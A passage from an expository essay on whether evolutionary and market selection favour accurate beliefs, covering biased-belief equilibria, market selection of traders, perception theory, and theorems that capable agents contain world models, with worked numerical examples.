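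These numbers are for the equilibrium with the most passing. In other equilibria, coarse reasoners always stop immediately and never learn how their opponents would have responded. In a more competitive version of the game, where a player gets nothing whenever the opponent stops, realists earn more than coarse reasoners whatever their share of the population, even in the equilibrium with the most passing.

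### Wishful thinking about an opponent

In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) allow almost any distortion of the opponent's action. Each player has a rule that turns the opponent's actual action into a perceived one, and plays a best reply to the perceived action. In equilibrium, neither player could earn more with a different rule.

Their main example has two shops at opposite ends of a street. Customers are spread evenly along the street, and each chooses the shop where the price plus the distance is lower. A shopkeeper whose rival charges $p$ does best to charge $(p+1)/2$. Two accurate shopkeepers each charge 1 and earn 0.5.

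Now suppose that whenever her rival charges a price $p$ between 0.5 and 2, she believes he is charging $2p - 1$. Her best reply to that belief is $p$, so she matches his price without meaning to. Two such shopkeepers can both charge 2, each believing that the other charges 3, and earn 1 each. If one of them corrects her belief, she undercuts her rival, he matches her lower price, and this continues until both charge 1 and earn 0.5 again.

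Heller and Winter find that wishful thinking, in which players believe their opponent is acting more favourably than he is, survives in games with strategic complements or strategic substitutes. Pessimism survives in the less common games where actions are strategic complements for only one player. If either player has a strictly dominant strategy, biased beliefs have no effect.

But the shopkeeper must keep believing that her rival charges 3 when the rival charges 2, even though she could easily check. Heller and Winter do not model how such a belief forms. They suggest that people protect convenient beliefs by avoiding some sources of information or by committing to an ideology. People don't need to protect a wrong belief about the slope of demand in this way, because it is consistent with the prices they see.

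### Errors that survive without an opponent

In the models discussed so far, errors survive because other people react to them. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) leaves out those reactions. Each generation fits its hypotheses to the previous generation's results, and sets of hypotheses that lead to actions with higher payoffs become more common. A few mutants then consider a wider set of hypotheses. An equilibrium resists the mutation if behaviour can return to what it was before.

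In one example, workers choose an effort level of 3, 4 or 5, and their income equals their effort plus noise. The true tax rate is one sixth on income up to 5.33 and eleven twelfths on anything above. The best choice is 4, but workers who believe in a flat tax estimate a rate of 21% and choose 5. Mutants who allow the rate to rise smoothly with income can fit the data better. But the data come from people whose incomes lie close to the threshold, where the rate jumps, so the mutants conclude that the rate climbs steeply everywhere and choose 3. They end up worse off than the flat-tax believers, and their theory dies out.

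Which equilibria survive depends on how agents widen their models:

| Equilibrium | Mutation | Does it resist? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs fit everything agents observe | Any wider model | Yes |
| The action is the only best reply to every best-fitting hypothesis | Slightly wider limits on the hypotheses | Yes |
| The same | Dropping one assumption entirely | Yes, if the new action pays no more |
| Several actions are best replies, and agents use all of them | Slightly wider limits | No, if every action the better fit suggests pays more; otherwise yes |
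| Some best reply is unused | A model whose action produces decisive evidence for it | No |

The fourth case covers a seller who can charge 2 or 10. She would earn 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one, but her model makes both look equally good. If sellers charge 2 more than about 97% of the time, mutants mainly notice that sales at that price are higher than expected, so they raise their estimate of overall demand, switch to 10 and earn far less. If sellers charge 10 more than about 3% of the time, mutants notice how few customers buy at that price, so they switch to 2 and earn more. The error therefore survives only when it costs sellers no more than about 2% of what they could earn.

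Varied experience also makes errors easier to correct. Suppose a buyer doesn't realize that sellers with better goods ask for more. She bids 2, so she never buys the best goods and never sees what they are worth. She expects a bid of 3 to earn her 1.85, less than the 1.90 she gets now, but it would actually earn 2.27. Dropping her false assumption doesn't help, because she has no data on the goods she fails to buy. But if her own need for the goods varies, she sometimes bids 3 and sees what the best ones are worth. Mutants who drop the assumption then learn that they should always bid 3.

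In the last row of the table, mutants can overturn an error even if they do badly themselves. Fudenberg and Lanzani give the example of thalidomide. Doctors began prescribing it for morning sickness after noticing a similarity with insomnia, and it severely harmed unborn children. Through this tragedy, researchers also learned that the drug blocks the growth of blood vessels, which led to its use against myeloma, a cancer.

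These errors are all more fragile than those that survive in games. A mutation that adds the truth to agents' model overturns any equilibrium in which they act suboptimally and their beliefs don't fit what they see. He and Libgober also find that in one-person problems, agents with a correct model do at least as well as others in the long run, unless the data fit more than one hypothesis equally well. The mistaken belief in a flat tax survives only while nobody considers the actual tax schedule. In a game, a firm that misjudges the slope of demand outperforms even rivals who know the true slope.

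### Two errors that cancel out

An agent can also compensate for a false belief with a distorted preference. In Pin and Rozzi (2026), *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure*, a worker's payoff is highest when her effort equals her true return to effort, and other people's effort has no effect on it. She misjudges her return but also wants to conform to her peers. If she believes that her return is $\hat\alpha$, her peers' average effort is $E$, and $\lambda$ is the weight she puts on conformity, she chooses

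$$x = (1-\lambda)\hat\alpha + \lambda E.$$

Suppose a worker's true return is 10, she believes it is 6, and her peers average 12. If her degree of conformity is $\lambda = 2/3$, she chooses exactly 10. Pin and Rozzi show that selection among workers with the same false belief favours this degree of conformity. Her payoff may not contradict her belief, because she doesn't know the highest payoff she could get. If she receives 100, she can conclude that 108 was possible and that she lost 8 by working harder than suited her but less hard than her peers.

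A worker who knows her return and ignores her peers also chooses 10 and earns the same, so selection for payoff doesn't favour her over the conformist. The two behave differently only when circumstances change. If the peers' average rose to 15, the conformist would raise her effort to 12 and earn less, while the other worker would stay at 10.

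## When selection favours accurate beliefs

A wrong belief about demand costs a baker money unless somebody responds to it, in which case it can help her. How accurate beliefs become under selection therefore depends on how often bakers act without an opponent, and on whether they hold the same belief when they face one.

### Days without a rival

Suppose each baker spends a share $r$ of her days in a village where she is the only seller. On the other days she competes in the town market, with $a = 100$ and $b = 0.5$ as before. In the village, a baker of type $\tau$ brings $(100+\tau)/2$ loaves and earns

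$$2500 - \frac{\tau^2}{4},$$

so a realist, who brings 50 loaves, earns the most. Game theorists call this playing against nature, because no other player affects the outcome.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that the population converges to the same degree of optimism whether bakers have no rival in a share $r$ of encounters or always have a rival but cannot see each other's types in that share. The results match because, in those encounters, a bias lowers a baker's payoff by $\tau^2/4$ and changes nobody else's behaviour.

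Optimism falls from 5.26 when bakers always face a rival to 2.65 when they face one half of the time, and to 0.53 when they face one on one day in ten. Realists take over completely only if bakers never face a rival. Even then, selection can't favour the truth unless somebody believes it, as Fudenberg and Lanzani's flat tax example showed.

### One belief for the village and another for the town

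This result assumes that a baker has the same bias everywhere. Suppose half of all days are village days and everyone has the surviving bias of 2.65. A newcomer is a realist in the village but an optimist of type 5.31 in town. She earns 1.75 more than the others in the village, because she bakes the right number of loaves. She also earns 1.76 more in town, where 5.31 is the best type against rivals of type 2.65.

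If bakers can separate their beliefs in this way, selection acts on each belief independently. The village belief becomes accurate, and the town belief converges to 5.26 no matter how rarely the bakers go to town.

| Share of village days, $r$ | Surviving optimism with a single belief | Surviving optimism in town with separate beliefs | Daily gain to the first baker who separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
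| 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.65 | 5.26 | 1.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 5.26 | 0.64 |

The single belief survives if keeping track of two takes a baker more effort than the daily gain in the last column is worth. Separating the beliefs could also fail if her rivals judge her by how she bakes in the village, because they will then take her for a realist and won't cut back in town.

Some distortions by their nature affect behaviour only in strategic encounters. A spiteful baker who is the only baker in a village has no rival to spite, so she brings 50 loaves, as a realist would. Spite therefore helps her in town without hurting her elsewhere.

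This matters when both beliefs and preferences can vary. Suppose a baker who judges demand correctly but is mildly spiteful, with $s = -0.13$, joins bakers with an optimism of 2.65. She brings 41.1 loaves to town, as they do, and earns the same there. In the village, where she has no rivals, she earns 1.75 more than they do. Whatever the residents' error about demand, an accurate entrant with a suitable attitude to her rivals can match their earnings in town and exceed them in the village. Selection therefore works against false beliefs when agents spend some time without opponents, but distorted preferences can replace those beliefs and still affect how agents compete.

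### Markets in which accurate forecasters get rich

According to the market selection hypothesis, financial markets favour accurate beliefs because traders who misjudge the odds lose money to those who don't. Whether this is true depends on what people can trade and how much they save.

Suppose each year is equally likely to be wet or dry. Two traders start with equal wealth. One knows the odds, while the other believes that 60% of years are wet. Each year they can buy one claim that pays out only if the next year is wet and another that pays out only if it is dry, in any quantities. Both have logarithmic utility, so they save a fixed fraction of their wealth and divide it between the two claims in proportion to the probabilities they believe in.

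A wet year multiplies the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the accurate trader's by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$, and a dry year multiplies it by $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. One year of each therefore multiplies it by 0.96. After 50 wet years and 50 dry ones, she owns about 11% of all wealth, and after another 100 years with the same split, less than 2%. The traders' shares of wealth change exactly as an observer's confidence in their two theories would under Bayes' rule.

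According to Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders follow the same savings rule, those who maximize expected logarithmic utility end up with all the wealth. If none of them maximize it, the best forecasters need not prosper most. Sandroni let traders choose how much to save. If they are equally patient, those who make accurate predictions become the most prosperous and drive out those who do not, whether or not anyone has logarithmic utility.

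Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any Pareto-optimal allocation, where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Survival then depends only on beliefs and patience, and patience can outweigh an error. If the mistaken trader in the example saves 98% of her wealth each year and the accurate one saves 95%, the mistaken trader's relative wealth grows by about 2% every two years, and she eventually owns nearly all the wealth.

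Their result applies to complete markets, in which people can buy a claim on every possible future situation. Blume and Easley (2007), *Market Competition and Selection*, explains that the result holds because complete markets let people bet on every difference of opinion. The mistaken trader is certain that 60% of years will be wet in the long run, when the actual share is 50%. She is therefore willing to sell everything she would have consumed in a future where the share is 50%.

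When markets are incomplete, traders with accurate beliefs can disappear. Suppose the only investment is an orchard. Optimists bid up its price until the true return is poor. An accurate trader sees this and spends her money instead of saving it, so the optimists end up owning the orchard. Blume and Easley point out that saving little is her best choice, even though it drives her out of the market.

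Complete markets also select among traders who learn. Bayesians whose hypotheses include the truth outlast those whose hypotheses do not. Among Bayesians who do include the truth, those with fewer unknowns to estimate have an advantage. If wet years do not come in runs, a trader who allows for the possibility that they do takes longer to learn the odds and loses wealth relative to one who never considered it.

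### Accurate prices without accurate traders

The results of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley assume a limited number of different beliefs. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, allows a continuum of them and finds that the market can then favour lucky traders with inaccurate beliefs over traders with accurate ones.

In the main example, an urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Each period somebody draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, and the traders bet on the colour of the next draw. Skilled traders can see into the urn, so they always know the odds. Each unskilled trader instead believes that the probability of red is fixed at some value, and these beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1.

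The share of red balls eventually settles at a value nobody can know in advance. Whatever that value is, some unskilled traders have believed in it from the start, and they made good bets while the skilled traders were still revising their odds. If traders are less risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies, the unskilled traders as a group also save more, and the skilled traders almost certainly vanish.

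Massari proves that the prices of short-term bets come to reflect the correct odds, even though the market has selected people who were always sure of one number and happened to be right. An economist who looked only at prices would wrongly conclude that the market had selected people who understood the urn.

### When other traders give way

In these models, a trader's error leads others to bet against her. Kyle and Wang (1997), *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, study a market with only two informed traders, both large enough to move the price. In that market, a trader's overconfidence instead makes her rival trade less. She may earn more than her rational rival, and more than she would if she were rational.

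The quantity game from the first section gives a simplified version. Two traders learn that a share is worth 12 more than its current price, and each share either buys raises the price by 1. Two rational traders buy 4 shares each and earn 16 each, as the two firms did. An overconfident trader reads too much into the same news and thinks the share is worth 15 more. She buys 6, and her rational rival, who expects her to drive up the price, buys only 3. She earns 18 and he earns 9.

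Two overconfident traders each buy 5 shares and earn 10. A rational trader would earn only 9 against an overconfident one, so overconfidence is more profitable whichever type the rival is. Kyle and Wang find that for some parameter values, two investment funds face a prisoner's dilemma in which both hire overconfident managers. In a similar model, Heifetz and colleagues find that a population of traders converges to a single optimistic type under their selection process.

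Traders can also misjudge how much competition they face. According to *Trading in Crowded Markets* (Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang, 2025), strategic traders trade more aggressively when they underestimate how crowded a market is, and they earn less than they expect. This shortfall doesn't prove that an error is harmful, since the optimistic bakers also earned less than they expected and still did better than realists.

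The main difference between Sandroni's traders and Kyle and Wang's is thus whether a particular opponent responds to a trader's error by leaving her more of the profit. The power to move prices is not enough to protect a trader whose beliefs are inaccurate. In Leoni, *Market Power, Survival and Accuracy of Predictions in Financial Markets*, one large trader manipulates prices in a complete market where everyone else takes prices as given. If all are equally patient and the others come to predict accurately but she does not, her consumption still falls to zero. She uses her influence to get better terms for giving up consumption in situations that she wrongly thinks will never happen, and when those situations occur, the others consume what she gave up.

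Bias can survive without any reaction from opponents if selection rewards something other than what traders want. *On the Survival of Overconfident Traders in a Competitive Securities Market* (Hirshleifer and Luo, 2000) studies traders who are too small to affect prices. Rational traders dislike risk, so they pass up some risky but profitable trades against "noise" traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Overconfident traders think their information is more precise than it is and trade more heavily on it. They earn higher expected profits than rational traders but have lower expected utility. Overconfidence can still spread because people imitate profitable strategies and can see another person's profit more easily than the risk behind it.

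As overconfident traders become more common, their own trades push prices against them, and rational traders profit by trading the other way. The long-run share of overconfident traders is

$$\frac{A^2\,\sigma_x^2\,\sigma_\theta^2\,\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 - \sigma_c^2},$$

or one if this expression exceeds one. Here $A$ is aversion to risk, $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of noise trading, $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the asset's value, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the true and the believed variance of the error in the traders' information. Let $A$, $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ equal 1 and let $\sigma_x^2 = 0.5$. Traders who believe that the error variance is half its true size then make up half of the informed population. If they believe it is a quarter, they make up only 17%. Doubling the noise when $\sigma_c^2 = 0.5$ drives out rational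 traders altogether.

Overconfidence helps traders here because it offsets their caution. A trader who knew the true precision of her information and didn't mind risk could make the same trades. People with accurate beliefs are therefore sure to do well only if they also want what selection rewards.

### What a variety of games can test

A single game tests only a small part of what an agent perceives. In Salahshour (2025), *Perceptual Rationality*, members of a group decide whether to contribute to a common fund, and their perceptions of the benefit and the cost evolve. Each person contributes if the perceived benefit exceeds the perceived cost. Suppose a contribution costs 1, the fund triples it, and five people share the result equally, so the contributor gets back 0.6. Someone who sees these numbers correctly doesn't contribute, and neither does someone who thinks the benefit is 0.1 and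 the cost 0.5. As long as the game stays the same, selection favours neither perception over the other.

Now suppose that the fund sometimes multiplies contributions by six, so that a contributor gets back 1.2. Someone who notices the improvement but still puts the benefit at only 0.2 refuses to contribute and misses a gain of 0.2. If the multiplier takes many values, only people who perceive the correct ratio of benefit to cost always choose well. They can still be wrong about both numbers, since a person who sees half the true benefit and half the true cost never makes a mistake in this game.

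Selection across a variety of games can also favour agents who represent their payoffs inaccurately. In *Smart Representations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2017) let ways of choosing compete across many different games instead of one. Each way of choosing combines a subjective representation of the situation with a rule for picking an action. In their case study, agents who think in terms of regret can have an evolutionary advantage, even though regret differs from fitness.

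The regret of an action is the gap between what it earned and the most the agent could have earned, given what the other player did. An agent who assigns probabilities to the other player's actions will choose the same action whether it minimises expected regret or maximises expected payoff. The two goals can lead to different actions if the agent has no idea of the probabilities and guards against the worst case.

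Two hunters can each catch a hare, worth 1, or try for a stag, worth 5 to each of them if both try and nothing otherwise. A hunter who maximizes her worst payoff always chooses the hare. A hunter who minimizes her worst regret chooses the stag, because she would miss out on 4 by wrongly choosing the hare and only 1 by wrongly choosing the stag. If the stag is worth only 1.5, she chooses the hare, because those regrets become 0.5 and 1.

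Suppose the two kinds of hunt are equally common. Hunters who minimize regret get an average payoff of 3 with their own kind and 0.5 with cautious hunters, while cautious hunters always get 1. Regret minimizers therefore spread once they make up more than a fifth of the population. They still need accurate information, because a hunter who misjudged the value of the stag would regret the wrong choices.

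### Does fitness beat truth?

Some cognitive scientists argue that selection works against truthful perception even when there is no opponent. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) let perceptual strategies compete in evolutionary games and found that strategies tuned to fitness routinely drove out those tuned to the true structure of the world. Truthful perception survived only when fitness always rose or always fell as the perceived quantity increased. They compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful without resembling the computer's inner workings.

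For example, suppose an animal chooses between two patches, each containing 1, 2, 3 or 4 grams of salt with equal probability. Too little or too much salt is bad, so patches with 2 or 3 grams are worth 4 and the others are worth 1. The animal's senses can make only one distinction.

If the animal distinguishes low amounts (1 or 2) from high ones (3 or 4), it learns how much salt there is but not whether the amount is good for it, and averages 2.5. If it distinguishes good amounts (2 or 3) from bad ones (1 or 4), it finds a good patch whenever there is one and averages 3.25. An animal that could tell all four amounts apart would also average 3.25. The fitness-tuned animal does better in this example because perception is limited, so an animal that distinguishes low from high cannot also distinguish good from bad.

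*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general theorem, in which a strategy that maximizes expected fitness does consistently better than one that estimates the true state of the world.

Suppose a berry has a 60% chance of being harmless and a 40% chance of being poisonous. Eating it has a payoff of 1 if it is harmless and −10 if it is poisonous. An animal that acts only on the likelier state eats the berry and loses 3.4 on average, while an animal that weighs both payoffs by their probabilities leaves it alone. The example shows the harm in acting on a single best guess, but the animal still needs accurate probabilities. If it weighed both payoffs but thought the berry was 95% safe, it would calculate an expected gain of 0.45 and eat it.

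The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects that the winning strategy is truthful too. According to the criticism on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019), the simulations show only that representing payoffs accurately beats representing something else accurately, in a game designed so that the two differ. Hoffman answered, in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), that he and his co-authors had already replied to this criticism in 2015. Part of the disagreement is about words. An animal that sees only "good" and "bad" patches is right about what it sees, but it can't tell a shortage of salt from an excess.

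### Why changing needs call for truth

That limitation lowers the animal's payoff when its needs change. Suppose it sweats heavily on hot days, when patches with 3 or 4 grams are worth 4 and the rest are worth 1. The animal that sees only whether a patch is good for an ordinary day now averages 2.5, no better than chance.

It could evolve a second distinction, for hot days. Its perceptions would then be as follows:

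| Salt in the patch | Good on an ordinary day? | Good on a hot day? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | No | No |
| 2 grams | Yes | No |
| 3 grams | Yes | Yes |
| 4 grams | No | Yes |

Each amount now produces a different pair of answers, so the animal can tell all four apart. Its senses are tuned only to fitness, yet they carry the same information as senses that measure salt exactly. If it later needs patches with exactly 1 gram of salt, it can find them without any further change in its perception.

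Berke and colleagues reply to Hoffman in this way, arguing that flexible goals require truthful perception. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, reach a similar conclusion from changes in the environment. They suggest that, up to a point, an organism gains by collecting information that seems useless at the time, even if its competitor's senses carry as many bits. In the salt example, an animal that can make only one distinction does better to separate low amounts from high ones if more than half of all days are hot, even though this distinction is useless on ordinary days.

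The argument holds only if the animal's senses stay the same when its needs change. If the animal could adjust them every morning, a single distinction between good and bad would again be enough. Similarly, a baker who can change her beliefs between the village and the town never needs an accurate belief in town.

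## Do selected agents end up with accurate and coherent world models?

Heifetz and colleagues describe the bakers who take over the market as optimists, but the equations would be the same if these bakers judged demand correctly and loved baking.

### A false belief or an unusual taste

An optimist of type $\tau$ expects each loaf to sell for $\tau$ more than it will. Another baker knows the true price but gets as much pleasure from each loaf as from $\tau$ in cash. Both maximize

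$$(a - bx_j - x_i)x_i + \tau x_i,$$

so they bake the same number of loaves, provoke the same reactions and earn the same. Selection on earnings cannot favour one over the other, just as it could not separate the woman with a conscience from the one who wrongly feared a fine.

Suppose a baker can have both an error $t$ about the starting price and a pleasure $e$ per loaf. Only the sum $t + e$ affects her behaviour. With $a = 100$ and $b = 0.5$, selection drives this sum to 5.26 but does not determine how it is split between $t$ and $e$. A baker who underestimates the starting price by 10 but enjoys each loaf as much as 15.26 in cash survives as easily as one who overestimates the price by 5.26 and gets no pleasure from her loaves.

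These bakers would choose differently in another kind of decision. Suppose that after everyone has baked, a speculator unexpectedly offers a baker 1,650 for her takings that day, which will be 1,551. The baker who loves baking accepts and gains 99. The optimist expects 1,773 and refuses. The pessimist who loves baking expects only 1,130, so she would accept as little as 1,200 and lose 351. The optimist's error about the takings brings no strategic benefit here, because her rival has already baked. If the speculator makes his offer one day in a hundred, she earns about 1 less per day than the accurate baker, and selection now favours accuracy.

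### What follows about learning

Heifetz and colleagues doubt that people will learn to update their beliefs correctly or that they will reach a common prior. People have a common prior if they start from the same probabilities, so that they disagree only when they have seen different evidence.

In the model, agents benefit from keeping the right bias, but this supports a conclusion about learning only if the bias is a belief that persists despite contrary evidence. A taste for baking doesn't have to resist evidence to persist, because market prices can't prove a preference wrong.

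How much resistance a belief needs depends on how long the baker stays in business. Suppose prices vary randomly around their true average, and a baker starts out 5.26 too optimistic, with as much confidence as if she had already seen ten days of prices. By Bayes' rule, her optimism after $n$ days is on average

$$5.26 \times \frac{10}{10 + n},$$

or 2.63 after 10 days and 0.53 after 90. If her initial confidence were worth a thousand days, she would still be 4.8 too optimistic after 90 days, and she would earn more. But stubbornness helps only if the initial error is useful. A baker who starts out 20 too optimistic does better if she learns quickly.

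An agent can follow Bayes' rule and never correct an error, because a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data. A baker who is certain that the price starts from 105.26 can update correctly for ever without changing her mind. The firms in *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* are Bayesians of this kind, because their models exclude the true slope of demand. The survival of an error therefore does not show that its holder updates incorrectly. However, He and Libgober cite a separate result by Massari and Newton (2020), in which rules that depart from Bayes' rule earn higher payoffs.

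Whether the bakers share a common prior also depends on how one interprets the model. Selection leaves a single type, so every baker ends up with the same bias. If they all sell into the same demand, they all believe that prices start from 105.26, so they share a wrong prior. If instead each baker overrates only her own bread and thinks her rival overrates his, they disagree permanently. The equations fit both cases because a baker's earnings depend on how much bread her rival brings, not on its starting price.

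### Pursuing fitness, being right and being coherent

The result is easier to interpret if we separate three properties that economists often combine under the word "rational". An agent can pursue its fitness, it can have accurate beliefs, and it can be coherent, meaning that its choices fit one stable utility function and one set of probabilities. These properties can come apart:

| Baker | Cares only about her takings | Judges demand correctly | Coherent |
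|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loves baking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Optimist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would pay to swap rye flour for wheat, wheat for spelt, and spelt for rye | No | Yes | No |

The model has no counterpart to the last baker, who can pay for three swaps and end up with the flour she started with. Every type in the model maximizes a definite function, and in equilibrium every type correctly predicts what its rival will do. Heifetz and colleagues show that in almost every smooth game, selection does not lead everyone to pursue fitness. But their theorem assumes that agents are coherent, so it doesn't show whether selection produces coherence.

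Coherence is also a weak requirement in a single game. Whatever rule $R(x_j)$ a baker uses to choose her quantity $x_i$ in response to her rival's quantity $x_j$, she acts as if she were maximizing $-(x_i - R(x_j))^2$. Her choices can contradict one another only if she faces several different decisions.

The usual argument that selection leads to coherence comes from theorems about betting. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) collects these and other results on the kinds of agents that selection favours. The betting theorems typically prove that if a strategy doesn't maximize expected utility, some other strategy does better whatever happens. Wentworth notes that selection will remove the inferior strategy only if the better one is available and the process can find it. The theorems also tend to assume something like money and an agent without internal state.

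An agent with internal state can avoid losing money without having a single utility function. Suppose two partners own a bakery and change flour only if both agree. One prefers rye and the other wheat, so they keep whichever they already have. Nobody can get them to make a series of swaps that ends where it began, but their choice of flour depends on which one they had before. Wentworth therefore suggests that the natural outcome is a committee of utility maximizers, though he describes the version with probabilities as a conjecture.

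The betting theorems are also harder to apply to games, because they compare strategies facing the same bets, while opponents in a game may offer different bets to different agents. In the retaliation game, yielding to a grab always leaves an agent better off than retaliating, yet visible retaliators spread because nobody grabs from them.

Selection can even favour incoherent agents. Galeazzi and Franke's hunters, who minimize their worst regret, can displace more cautious hunters across a mixture of games. Yet an option that such a hunter rejects can change her choice between the others. When a shared stag is worth 1.5 and a hare 1, she chooses the hare. Suppose she can also hunt boar, which gives her 2.5 if the other hunter goes for the stag and −1 if he doesn't. Her worst regret is then 1.5 for the hare, 1 for the stag and 2 for the boar, so she switches to the stag. No single utility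 function and set of probabilities would make her strictly prefer the hare in the first case and the stag in the second.

### When a false belief is the easier commitment

If an accurate baker who loves baking does as well as an optimist, a strategic advantage in this market does not require a false belief. A manager with a sales bonus, or a baker committed to a fixed quantity, can get the same advantage while judging demand correctly.

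The entrant's error in He and Libgober's example with two games would be unnecessary if preferences could vary. She wins 40% of the time because she wrongly thinks that her opponent doesn't matter, whereas no fixed belief is certain to beat the realists' 35%. But an entrant who correctly recognized each game, and liked action 2 in game A and action 1 in game B, would also win 40% of the time. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* excludes such an entrant because it gives all agents the same utility function and lets only their beliefs vary.

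A false belief may still be the easier way to commit an agent to a strategy. First, selection may have no suitable tastes to work with. If every shopkeeper wants only money, only a false belief can commit her. Second, nobody can secretly cancel a sincere error the way an owner can cancel a manager's bonus.

The third is that accuracy takes effort. A baker with a fixed belief doesn't have to study the market, but this works only if the market is stable. Suppose demand changes with the season, so that the price starts from 80 half the time and from 120 the other half. Against realists who know the season, a baker who always believes the price starts from 105.26 earns about 105 less than a realist would in the weak season and 101 less in the strong one. Both losses are far larger than the 7 that the best optimist gains when demand is constant.

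### Competence in changing conditions

Other theorems show what an agent must know, given what it can do. One is the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, described by Wentworth, in which selection rewards both good results and small memories. Suppose a baker reads a market report in the morning and learns only later which of many decisions she faces. If these decisions are varied enough, the best summary for her to remember is equivalent to the probability of each state of the market, given the report.

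Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a result about agents that cope with changed conditions. They consider a single decision and assume the following:

- The utility function is known.
- The decision does not influence the environment on which utility depends.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.
- The agent is told what has changed and then decides well without further practice. It can do this for every "local intervention", which alters one variable without regard to the others, and for every random mixture of such interventions.

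If the agent always decides optimally, its decisions determine, for almost all such problems, the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that affect utility. If its decisions fall short of the optimum by at most $\delta$, they determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

Decisions can reveal the probabilities an agent acts on. Suppose a street seller earns 3 from umbrellas if it rains, 1 from sunglasses if it doesn't, and nothing if she brings the wrong goods. Umbrellas are the better choice if the chance of rain is above one quarter. Now we tell her that somebody will force the weather to be sunny with probability $q$. If $p$ is the natural chance of rain, the new chance of rain is $(1-q)p$. If she switches to sunglasses once $q$ passes 0.5, then $0.5p = 0.25$, so she acts as if $p$ were 0.5.

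Interventions also reveal what causes what. Wet pavement may help an agent predict rain, but she should ignore it if she hears that somebody hosed the street. To do well in both situations, she has to treat wet pavement as an effect of rain.

The calculation works only if we know what she wants. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that the theorem takes utility as given and lets us infer only the model. Suppose the seller also enjoys selling umbrellas, and this enjoyment is worth as much to her as earning 0.2. She then switches at $q = 0.6$, and an observer who assumes she wants only money will conclude that she puts the chance of rain at 62.5%.

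A wider range of questions can correct this mistake. If we force rain with probability $r$ and sunshine the rest of the time, her belief about the natural weather no longer matters. She now switches at $r = 0.2$ instead of 0.25, which reveals her taste for umbrellas. We can then work out that she believes the true 50%. The speculator's offer similarly separated the optimist from the baker who loved baking.

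### Competence at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe each one and reach it from any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another is fixed. The agent receives goals of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

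They prove that for any $n$ above 1, one can estimate every transition probability $P$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method relies on goals that offer a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. Before making ten attempts, it must bet on either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. A competent robot bets on more than $k$ when $k$ is 6 or lower, and on at most $k$ when $k$ is 7 or higher. It wins 65% of the time at $k = 6$ and 62% of the time at $k = 7$. The point where it switches bets shows that the door opens about seven times in ten.

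If the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the largest possible errors are:

| Steps in the longest goals | Error when $P = 0.5$ | Error when $P = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

For a rare event, the error can exceed the probability, so even a capable agent may know little about it. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can learn nothing about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in the next step.

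In experiments with a randomly generated environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

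### Why the theorems do not conflict

An optimistic baker fails the test of competence. When she meets another optimist, she expects a price of 42.1, but the actual price is 36.8. If her goal were to bet correctly on whether the price will exceed 40, she would be wrong almost every time. She earns more than a realist would in her place, but the theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents who do well at many goals, so it implies nothing about what she knows.

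The baker who loves baking could pass the test, because she could use her accurate knowledge of demand to pursue a different goal if she were given one. Her case is consistent with both kinds of theorem, since one kind concerns what an agent knows and the other concerns whether it pursues its own fitness.

The theorems also assume a different environment from the one in these strategic games. In Richens and colleagues' model, the same action in the same state has the same consequences whoever takes it. But a baker's rival brings fewer loaves because he knows that she is an optimist. Richens and Everitt exclude even decisions that affect the environment, although they expect their theorems to extend to such cases. That extension would cover a rival who reacts to how many loaves she brings, but not necessarily one who reacts to her beliefs.

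Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's success is measured in its own model of the world instead of the real one, the same procedure recovers that subjective model, including its errors. It would therefore recover a starting price of 105.26 from an optimist who planned consistently for many goals.

### How much competence is enough?

Whether selection produces an accurate world model thus depends on whether it rewards competence at enough different tasks. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that the policy of an agent optimal for only one reward does not contain full information about the environment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that competence at a limited set of tasks implies a partial model, which covers the actions those tasks require.

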